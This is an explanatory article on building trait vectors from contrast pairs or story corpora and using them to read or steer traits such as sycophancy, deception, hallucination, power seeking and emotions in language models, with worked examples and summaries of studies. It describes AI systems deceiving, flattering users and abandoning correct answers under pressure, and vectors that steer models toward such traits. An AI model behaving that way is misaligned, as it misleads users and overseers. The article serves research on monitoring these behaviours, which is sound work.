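# Reading a language model's traits with vectors built from contrast pairs or with pre-made vectors

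## What does it mean to read a trait from a model's activations?

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record the intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers use them to estimate how strongly a model exhibits a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deceptiveness or an emotion concept like fear. They usually do this with a vector, which is a direction in the space of activations along which texts that show the trait score higher than texts that do not. They can build the vector from examples they choose or use an existing one.

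### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model turns text into a prediction. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each an ID number ("cat" might become 1777). A lookup table replaces the ID with a list of numbers. Each layer of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then updates that list with information from other tokens in the text. The model then converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

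The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Most trait vectors live in the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal computations, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, h′ is the stream after attention adds its output, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The stream at layer 12 is therefore the token embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

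To read a trait, you first have to choose which activations to use, and the result can depend on that choice. A model has one residual-stream activation per token per layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), one of the deception examples is 56 tokens long and the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, which gives 1,792 activations. Bajwa and Poesio use the activations of seven tokens at layer 12.

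### Concepts as directions

Reading a trait with a vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, some concepts correspond to a direction in activation space, and how far an activation lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In its strong form, this is true of all concepts, so an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions φᵢ, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where the weights αᵢ depend on the input.

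If the directions φ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of h and φ₁ is exactly α₁. If the directions overlap, the score also includes part of every other concept present, in proportion to how much that concept's direction overlaps with φ₁. Overlap is hard to avoid if models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe this second hypothesis, called superposition, as influential but unproven for large models. Braun gives an example from steering, in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

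The strong form of the hypothesis is probably false. Braun cites experiments in which distance along an axis separated different kinds of thing rather than degrees of one thing, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. To read one trait, only the weak form has to hold, and only for that trait and the texts being read.

### A worked example in two dimensions

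Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two texts that show a trait give the activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two texts that do not show it give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages of the two groups are (4,2) and (1,2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the trait vector, (3,0), which is called the difference of means.

To score an activation h against a vector v, we project h onto v by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of v. With v = (3, 0), a new activation (2.8, 7) gets (3 × 2.8 + 0 × 7) / 3 = 2.8. The large second coordinate has no effect because the second coordinate of v is 0.

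| Activation | Group | Projection | Cosine similarity with (3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | trait | 3 | 0.95 |
| (5,3) | trait | 5 | 0.86 |
| (1,1) | non-trait | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1,3) | non-trait | 1 | 0.32 |
| (2.8,7) | new | 2.8 | 0.37 |

A yes-or-no reading needs a threshold. The group averages project to 4 and 1, so we can use their midpoint, 2.5. The new text projects to 2.8, just above the threshold, so we read it as showing the trait.

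Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation, so it measures only the angle. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The choice matters here because the new activation ranks below the non-trait activation (1,1) by cosine. Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two vectors, and what counts as a large value then depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.71 in the plane and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google.

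AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a vector without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random trait example scores above a random non-trait example, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering. The trait example scores higher in all four trait/non-trait pairings of the original activations, so AUROC is 1. Suppose the new text doesn't show the trait. Its score of 2.8 is still below the lowest trait score of 3, so AUROC stays at 1 even though the threshold of 2.5 misclassified the text. If the text had scored 4, the trait example would have scored higher in five of the six pairings, for an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC means that some threshold would work well, but we still have to find that threshold.

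### Reading and steering

Reading a trait doesn't change the model's computation, whereas steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text. For example, adding (3,0) to the non-trait activation (1,1) gives (4,1), which is well past the threshold. The model's output may still not show the trait, because the output depends on what the later layers compute from the altered activation.

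The best vector for reading a trait may be the wrong one for steering, and the four points show one reason. In the trait group the two coordinates rise together, so subtracting some of the second from the first cancels part of the spread within the group. Fisher's linear discriminant does this by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance (a table of how the coordinates vary together). For these points it gives the direction (2,−1), which doubles the separation from 18 to 36, measured as the squared gap between the group averages divided by the variance within groups. The new activation (2.8,7) falls on the non-trait side of this vector, although the vector is only 27 degrees from the difference of means. Steering with (2,−1), however, would push down the second coordinate, on which the two groups do not differ on average.

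*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a graded series of directions from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference of means. The steering comparisons held the side effect on unrelated text fixed, so that no direction could appear to steer better by disturbing the model more. Reading worked best near the discriminant end, with AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best reading direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment it did about as well, so the loss from using one vector for both reading and steering depends on the concept.

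The gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and about real ones. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The direction that did produce refusals separated the questions with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The gap does not appear for every behaviour, since a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting.

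One can also test a vector's influence by ablation, which removes its direction from the activations at every layer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, their vector had an AUROC of 0.778, and ablating it lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector's AUROC was 0.710, still well above chance, but ablating it had no measurable effect. They infer that vectors that detect capitulation better also have more causal influence on it. That may hold within their setup, but they tested only a handful of ablations, and the perfect detector that failed to steer Gemma is evidence against it as a general rule.

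Discriminants usually read a trait better and differences of means usually steer better, but there are exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio compared the difference of means with logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe (a simple classifier on activations, whose weights also define a direction). On new data, the pattern held for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but reversed for sycophancy. They suspect their data caused the reversal, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference in their steering vectors.

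A successful steering demonstration is evidence that the vector is related to the trait, but it doesn't show how often readings from the vector would be wrong when used to monitor the trait.

### Where the method came from

Reading traits from activations builds on earlier work with word embeddings, which showed in 2013 that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A few years later, researchers applied linear probes to the inner layers of image classifiers. The present form dates from 2023 and 2024. Turner and colleagues' activation addition (2023) took the difference in activations between two prompts and added it back during generation. In the same year, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which took a principal component of such differences (the direction in which they vary most) and also used it as a "reading vector". For contrastive activation addition,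 Panickssery and colleagues (2024) averaged the difference over hundreds of matched multiple-choice pairs, in which one option showed a behaviour and the other did not, and used the averages to steer seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models. Sadeghi and Becker point out that such an average is the difference of means, up to a scale factor.

### Building a vector or taking one as found

A purpose-built vector is one the user makes from data chosen for the trait and model being studied. The data usually consist of contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs made to be alike except that one shows or elicits the trait. A pre-made vector is one the user reuses unchanged from someone else's work or from another model, trait or task.

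The two routes overlap because most pre-made vectors were originally built from contrasting data for a specific purpose. Bajwa and Poesio export their probes and steering directions as small files that an interface uses to score any conversation, and Aamir and Bin Adil release their fitted capitulation directions. Anyone who downloads such a file is relying on someone else's choice of examples, model, and question. A vector for "abandons a correct trivia answer when challenged" may not suit a user who wants to know about flattery. The main exceptions are the features of sparse autoencoders, which a network learns without labels and people name afterwards.

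Building a vector from contrast pairs takes data and effort, and the builder is responsible for any difference between the two sides of each pair other than the trait. Using a pre-made vector avoids that work, but the user then relies on someone else's choices, which are sometimes undocumented.

### What "strong" and "reliable" can mean

Claims that a vector detects a trait strongly can refer to three measurements. One is the score gap, the difference between the two groups' average projections, which is 3 in the worked example. This gap depends on the scale of the model's activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a coordinate within a group was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, so raw gaps from the two cannot be compared. Galeone and colleagues give their gap a scale by comparing it with chance. Their gap between invented and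 real entities was 49.8, which is 6.9 times the average gap along 2,000 random directions.

AUROC removes the units, but it doesn't account for degrees of the trait. If a judge found (3,1) more sycophantic than (5,3), AUROC in the example would still be 1. The mistake would show up in the correlation between projections and judged behaviour. To measure this correlation, one collects many responses, has a person or another model rate each for the trait, and checks whether the ratings rise with the projections. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) made its vectors by contrasting responses that show a trait with responses that do not. It then varied the system prompt from trait-discouraging to trait-encouraging and compared the projection before the response with the trait in the response that followed. Errors by the judge also affect the correlation. When one of the two authors regraded 200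 of the capitulation responses by hand, the grading model agreed with him on 81%.

"Reliable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that rebuilding the vector from other examples or prompts for the same trait gives the same result. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The vectors pointed in different directions, yet they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Galeone and colleagues had two detectors that both separated their questions almost perfectly, although their directions were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.11). A low cosine between two versions of a vector therefore does not show that their readings disagree. Checking whether they do requires comparing their scores.

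The other meaning is that the same vector still works on new data. Several of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts from the source they were trained on. The best score was 0.992 on scenarios in which, as in the training data, only the instructions differed and the answer that followed was identical. The best score was 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which the answer itself was honest or deceptive.

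## How is a trait vector built from contrast pairs?

Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline automatically generates both sides of the contrast from a written description of the trait. Anthropic applied it to two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), but also covered politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Other groups have since reused the pipeline with small changes.

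### From a description to a vector

The user supplies the name of a trait and a short definition. A language model uses these to write five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. A system prompt is the standing instruction a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. For empathy, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, paired a request for deep understanding and compassion with a request to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings. The questions have to give the model a chance to show the trait. One of their questions was how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job.

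The model being studied then answers the questions under each of the ten system prompts. Karny and colleagues used all forty questions, which gave 400 replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from half the questions and kept the other half to check the vectors.

Models don't always follow a system prompt, so a judge model scores every reply for the trait from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept a reply from the trait side only if it scored above 50, and a reply from the opposite side only if it scored below 50. This filter can unbalance the data. If the model refuses mainly on certain questions, the trait side loses those questions and the opposite side keeps them, so the two averages differ in topic as well as in trait.

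At every layer, the pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, then over the replies on each side, and subtracts:

a_(i,ℓ) = (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ h_(i,t,ℓ)

v_ℓ = mean of a_(i,ℓ) over trait replies − mean of a_(i,ℓ) over opposite replies

Here h_(i,t,ℓ) is the activation for token t of reply i at layer ℓ, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in reply i. The activations are averaged within each reply first, so short and long replies count equally.

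This gives one candidate vector per layer, and the user has to pick a layer. Feng and colleagues picked the layer where steering with the vector was most effective. Karny and colleagues instead tested how well each layer's vector worked for reading. They had the writer produce 25 new system prompts per trait, five for each level of the trait from 1 to 5, and projected these prompts onto the vector at every layer. They kept layer 20, where the projection scores rose most regularly with the requested level across their eight traits. Since the best direction for reading is often not the best for steering, the best layer may differ too. A published vector from a layer chosen for steering may therefore work less well for reading the trait than a vector from another layer of the same model.

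### How well the readings predict behaviour

In Anthropic's monitoring test, projections taken before the reply were higher when the model went on to give an evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answer. Because the vector is built from tokens in which the model already shows the trait, this result means that some of the same signal is present before the answer begins.

The test used many questions under each system prompt. A strong overall correlation in such data can come entirely from differences between the system prompts. Suppose the judge gives trait scores of 0 and 20 to two replies under a discouraging prompt, and 80 and 100 to two replies under an encouraging prompt. If the projection is 1 for both replies under the first prompt and 5 for both under the second, the correlation over the four replies is 0.97, yet the projection can't distinguish between two replies under the same prompt.

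A developer who screens system prompts before release only needs the vector to track variation between prompts, but monitoring a chatbot with one fixed system prompt requires it to track variation within that prompt. A pooled correlation is weak evidence that it can.

Karny and colleagues measured variation between prompts by regressing each system prompt's projection on the trait level they had asked the writer to express. They reported R², the share of the variation in the projections that the trait level explains.

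| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouraging | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These results concern reading, but they compare the projection with the level the writer was asked for, not with how the model then behaved. They are also slightly optimistic, because the same regressions were used to choose the layer. The weakest results include two of the three traits that Karny and colleagues chose for their relevance to safety.

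The projections also responded to things other than the trait. Shorter system prompts had larger projections than longer ones with the same meaning, and projections were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise to long prompts, but their formula uses only the last token of the prompt, so the cause is unclear. The projections of two system prompts are comparable only if the prompts are of similar length.

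Anthropic's most demanding test of reading used training data. For each example, it compared the projections onto the trait vector of the example's reply and the reply the model would have given on its own. It then trained models on the examples with the highest differences, on those with the lowest, and on a random sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Training on the highest group produced more of the trait than training on the random sample, and the lowest group typically produced less. The pattern held after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples were not obviously problematic to a human reader, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high on sycophancy. However, the test compared large groups from the extremes, so it doesn't establish how often the reading of a single example is right.

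### Other sources of pairs

Generated replies resemble the text a monitor will have to process, but the two sides of each pair differ in wording, length and tone as well as in the trait. Other kinds of pairs control these differences more tightly.

In a multiple-choice pair, both inputs contain the same question and two possible answers, but each ends with the letter of a different answer. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks whether the model agrees that more power would help it achieve its objectives. One input ends with "(A)", for agreement, and the other with "(B)". The researchers record the activation at that letter, which is the only difference between the inputs. The dataset specifies which answer shows the trait, so no judge is needed. The letters for that answer have to alternate between A and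 B across the dataset, or the vector will include the difference between the letters. Even with balanced letters, the vector represents a choice between prepared answers, which may not resemble the trait in free conversation.

Matched sentences describe the trait and its opposite directly. Hao and colleagues contrasted an instruction to maximize control over decisions with an instruction to defer to humans. One such pair is enough to compute a vector, but the vector also contains every other difference between the two sentences. When they used vectors from single pairs to steer Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, the vectors generalized poorly in the 8B model and somewhat better in the 70B model.

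A third source is a fixed statement that the model processes twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The statement's tokens are the same both times, so neither wording nor length can explain a difference between their activations. The difference comes from the instruction, whose effect may not be the same as the effect of lying. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did far better on new scenarios of this kind than on role-play in which the answer itself was honest or deceptive.

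### Four ways to compute the direction

There are several ways to turn the activations into a vector. Let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the activations for the two members of pair i, let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and let n be the number of pairs.

**Difference of means.** The vector is the average of the pair differences:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this v minimises the average of ‖hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ − v‖². This means v is the single shift that brings the non-trait activations closest to their partners. That objective is natural for steering, which adds the same vector every time. Reading requires a vector that separates the two groups, which the objective doesn't optimise for.

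**First principal component of the pair differences.** The vector is the unit-length direction along which the differences vary most:

v = the unit vector that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ (v·(dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. This can be a poor choice, because subtracting d̄ removes exactly what the pairs have in common. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by the same vector, the differences would have no variance and the component would be undefined, although the data would be ideal.

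The choice of pairs can change the principal component of the differences but not their mean, and the two directions can be far apart. In the earlier worked example, the trait activations were (3,1) and (5,3), and the non-trait activations were (1,1) and (1,3). If we pair (3,1) with (1,3) and (5,3) with (1,1), the differences are (2,−2) and (4,2). Their mean is (3,0), as before, but they vary along their principal component, (1,2), which is 63 degrees from the mean. Projecting the four points onto (1,2) instead of the mean lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.75. If we pair (3,1) with (1,1) and (5,3) with (1,3), the differences are (2,0) and (4,0), and both methods give the same direction.

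Subtracting d̄ also changes the result. Without that step, the component for the first pairing is only 17 degrees from the difference of means, because a large difference shared by the pairs then counts as variation. In either case the component's sign is arbitrary, so one needs the labels to decide which end of the direction is the trait.

**Logistic regression.** This method ignores the pairing and trains a classifier on all the activations. With yᵢ = 1 for trait examples and −1 for the others, it chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

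Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is small when the classifier assigns high probability to the correct labels, and the second penalises large weights. The trait vector is w. Im and Li show that the first training step from w = 0 moves w close to the difference of means. Later steps can move it away, because giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group improves the classifier. A strong penalty keeps w near the difference of means, and a weak one lets it move further. The strength of the penalty matters most when there is little data. With thousands of coordinates per activation and only a few hundred examples, a classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly even if the labels are random.

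**Recursive feature machines.** This method fits a nonlinear predictor and then extracts the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, measure the similarity of two activations x and z by

K(x,z) = exp(−√((x−z)ᵀM(x−z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The method repeats two steps:

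1. Fit a predictor f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢK(z,xᵢ) to the labels, where the xᵢ are the training activations.
2. Replace M by (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where N is the number of training activations and ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction at xᵢ rises fastest.

The trait vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, which is the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v·∇f(xᵢ))². If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and v would point along its weights. The method can therefore differ from a linear classifier only if f is nonlinear. For example, suppose a trait is present when one coordinate is either very high or very low. The two group means are then about equal on that coordinate, so a linear method misses it, but the gradients of f still lie along that coordinate. A simple projection onto v wouldn't be enough to read such a trait, because examples with the trait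 would lie at both ends.

### Which method reads or steers better

Beaglehole and colleagues tested recursive feature machines for reading traits against linear regression, logistic regression and the principal-component method of representation engineering. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with each method using its best single layer. The first three columns give accuracy in percent, and the others give the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are true cases with the share of true cases that are flagged.

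| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear regression | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| Principal component | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.850 |

HaluEval and FAVA test for hallucinated content, AgentHarm and ToxicChat for harmful or toxic content, and TruthGen for untruthful answers. Recursive feature machines did best on three of the six tests, and a regression did best on the other three. Recursive feature machines beat logistic regression most clearly on the general HaluEval test, where directions built from question-answering data had to work on other text. The principal component was far behind on HaluEval and ToxicChat.

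Combining layers helped more consistently than changing the method. Beaglehole and colleagues projected each text onto vectors from every layer and trained a second predictor on the projections. The best combination beat the best single layer on all six tests, although the gain was negligible on AgentHarm and TruthGen. The resulting detector consists of many vectors and a second predictor, so it is harder to share and interpret than a single trait vector.

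Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) later compared linear probes with vectors from recursive feature machines in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. They used four models to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news. Linear probes were more accurate in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, with both methods using the same training and test sets. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve after correction for multiple comparisons. The direction of the result is consistent with AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

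The linear detector, though, used a second classifier to learn a weight for each layer, while the score from the recursive feature machines was a plain average over layers. Some of the 4.3 points may come from that second classifier. Both comparisons also concern properties of text that the model reads, and the ranking may differ for traits of the model's own behaviour.

For steering, the ranking depends on the task. Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. For all seven behaviours, the difference of means raised the probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions more than the other methods did. On open-ended questions, it was best for four behaviours and the classifier was best for three. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means. The classifier's vectors were much shorter, and Im and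 Li multiplied every vector by at most 3, so a classifier vector with a good direction could have lost because it was too short.

Beaglehole and colleagues found the opposite order when they steered two models to translate programs from Python to JavaScript. The regression methods and recursive feature machines beat the difference of means, and the principal component produced no valid translations. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages. The evidence against the principal component is fairly consistent across reading and steering. None of the other methods is reliably best, but a user with labelled data can compare them on held-out examples.

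### How many examples are enough

The first hundred pairs improve the vector most. Let g be the length of the true difference of means and V the total variance of the pair differences around it. The vector computed from n independent pairs has an expected squared length of g² + V/n, and its cosine with the true vector is about g/√(g² + V/n). If V is 40 times g², the cosine is 0.45 for 10 pairs, 0.85 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. Closely matched pairs reduce the number needed, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels in the difference, which makes V smaller.

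Steering experiments are roughly consistent with this. Hao and colleagues built vectors from different numbers of multiple-choice pairs and found that the steering effect levelled off at about 80 to 100 pairs. Vectors built from few pairs also harmed general performance more. Steering with a vector from a single pair lowered performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 31% in Llama 3 8B and 60% in Llama 3 70B. With 55 pairs, the 70B model lost 7% and the 8B model scored slightly above its normal level.

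Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also measured steering, testing 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. With vectors from small datasets, trait expression peaked at low steering strengths, while vectors from larger datasets tolerated stronger steering before text quality collapsed. They illustrate this with only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so it is hard to judge how much the pattern varies. They also found that as the dataset grew, the raw difference between the two sides shrank while steering improved. The calculation above predicts this shrinkage, because noise lengthens a vector built from few examples. In that example, the vector is 2.2 times its true length with 10 pairs and 1.2 times with 100.

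For reading, Hazenoot and colleagues trained linear probes on subsets of 1,000 labelled sentences. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and topic, probes trained on 100 sentences matched the accuracy of the leading recursive-feature-machine vector trained on all 1,000. With 250 sentences, they matched it in nine. So a few hundred examples seem enough to build a useful detector of a well-defined topic. Traits that take many forms probably need more, because the examples have to cover those forms.

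### Which token to read

The persona-vector pipeline averages activations over the reply's tokens, while the multiple-choice method uses the activation at the last token. The choice matters for reading traits because a trait may show throughout a reply or in only a few words. Averaging weakens the signal in the second case, which may have happened in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data.

Hazenoot and colleagues compared reading the last token, the average over all tokens, and the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. The last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental topics, and the maximum gave the highest for social and governance topics.

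Averaging activations worked best for measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences on the topic and checked whether the scores rose with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for probes on averaged activations, 0.61 to 0.89 for probes using whichever option had classified single sentences most accurately, and 0.41 to 0.83 for vectors from recursive feature machines. This supports averaging for a monitor that has to grade the degree of a trait, although the experiment varied the number of relevant sentences and not how intense each one was.

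A reading from the last token also depends on the prompt around the text. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a fixed prompt about the topic. Across seven prompts, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. For one model, the range was only 1.4 points when they used the maximum over tokens. Prompts that defined the topic did much better than a bare sentence or a short question. A last-token vector should therefore be used with the same prompt format it was made with.

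A vector can also be read at a token position that wasn't used to build it. Karny and colleagues built their vectors by averaging over reply tokens, but projected the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto them. This gives a score before the model writes anything, but it assumes that the trait has the same direction at both positions. Their lower R² values could be due to a poor vector or to that assumption being false, and the regressions don't show which.

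### Does it matter which model writes the prompts?

Feng and colleagues tested this for steering. They extracted personality vectors for Llama-3-8B with prompts from four writers and measured the result on PersonalityBench, which tests how well a model expresses a requested personality.

| Writer of the contrast prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
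| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Larger writer models did better, but even the smallest led to a higher score than the 8.39 reached by prompting the model to adopt the personality. The pipeline therefore does not need a frontier model for common personality traits. That may not hold for harmful traits, where a writer model might produce weak prompts or refuse to write them. The result may not apply to reading traits either. If a writer model added the same irrelevant difference to every pair, such as a request for brevity in the prompts for the trait, the vector would score short replies as showing the trait. Steering with that vector could still succeed, because the replies would show the trait and also be short.

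### When the two sides barely differ

The method needs the model to show the trait on one side of the pairs and not on the other. If the model refuses to show the trait, both sides contain ordinary replies. If the model shows the trait by default and the opposing prompt doesn't suppress it, both sides contain the trait. In either case g is small, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/g², so halving g quadruples the number of pairs.

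Karny and colleagues suggest that their safety-related vectors may be weaker partly because their filter discarded refusals, which left fewer replies to average. They also note that hallucination is hard to elicit on demand. Their data don't directly support either explanation. Direct support would require comparing the number of replies left after filtering with the quality of the vectors.

The steering results of Feng and colleagues show both problems. The judge's scores for trait expression, from 0 to 100, were:

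| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |

Adding the "dependable" vector had almost no effect because the model already scored near the top of the scale, but subtracting it lowered the score from 93.5 to 68.9. A trait the model shows by default can still give a usable vector if the opposing prompt works. This is a reason to contrast the trait with its opposite rather than with the model's normal behaviour.

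"Self-interested" barely moved, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But "careless" started even lower and rose to 96.2, so a low starting score doesn't by itself prevent steering. Bas and Novak found misaligned behaviours such as hallucination, sycophancy and power seeking among the easiest to steer. Their hallucination vector raised the trait score by over 60 points compared with prompting, so a trait that is hard to elicit with a prompt may still have a direction that controls it. Karny and colleagues had their weakest reading for hallucination, though in a smaller model and with a different measure.

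Steering can also weaken a behaviour the model already shows. Im and Li found that when the model already preferred the target answer to a question, adding the difference of means lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's shorter vectors raised it slightly. The difference of means is the best average shift from non-trait to trait activations. Adding it to an activation that is already on the trait side can push the model outside the range in which the vector works.

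Bas and Novak found no relationship between the distance separating the two sides and how well the vector steers, across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). They describe this distance both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it isn't clear which one they tested. The result doesn't rule out a relationship for reading, where the aim is to separate the two groups. The judge's scores on both sides are still worth checking before computing the vector. If the trait side averages 8 and the opposite side 5, the pairs contain little of the trait, and most of the difference between their activations will come from something else.

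## How is a trait vector built from a corpus of stories, and does the corpus matter?

Contrast pairs work best for traits that have a natural opposite. Many emotions, such as nostalgia and jealousy, have no clear opposite. An alternative is to collect texts for many emotions and compare each emotion with the average of all of them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used short stories to do this for 171 emotions in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

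### The stories

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself. The researchers gave it 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbor who wants to install a fence. For each combination of topic and emotion word, it wrote 12 stories, each about a paragraph long, in which a character feels that emotion. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

The instructions ruled out the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Without this rule, a vector for "nervous" might detect little more than the word "nervous". The rule doesn't prevent stock phrases, though. A character wipes their palms on their jeans in two of the five published "nervous" stories and in one of the "desperate" stories.

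The researchers checked the corpus by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions, but they gave no pass rate. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated a new corpus with the same model and prompt and repeated the check. Of 300 stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, but only one person graded them.

### From stories to vectors

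The method averages the activations over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, because the emotion may not be apparent before then. Most of the results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Let m_e be the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, and m̄ the average of all 171 of these. The raw vector is

v_e = m_e − m̄

This is still a difference of means. Since m̄ contains m_e with a weight of 1/171, the formula is equivalent to

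v_e = (170/171) × (m_e − average of the other 170 emotions)

The vector therefore has the same direction as one built by contrasting the stories for "nervous" with the stories for all the other emotions.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics' average contribution cancels in the subtraction. Anything else the stories have in common also cancels, such as being English fiction or having Sonnet's writing style. The stories are matched only as groups, not one to one as in contrast pairs, so the method relies on averaging over many stories to even out their individual differences.

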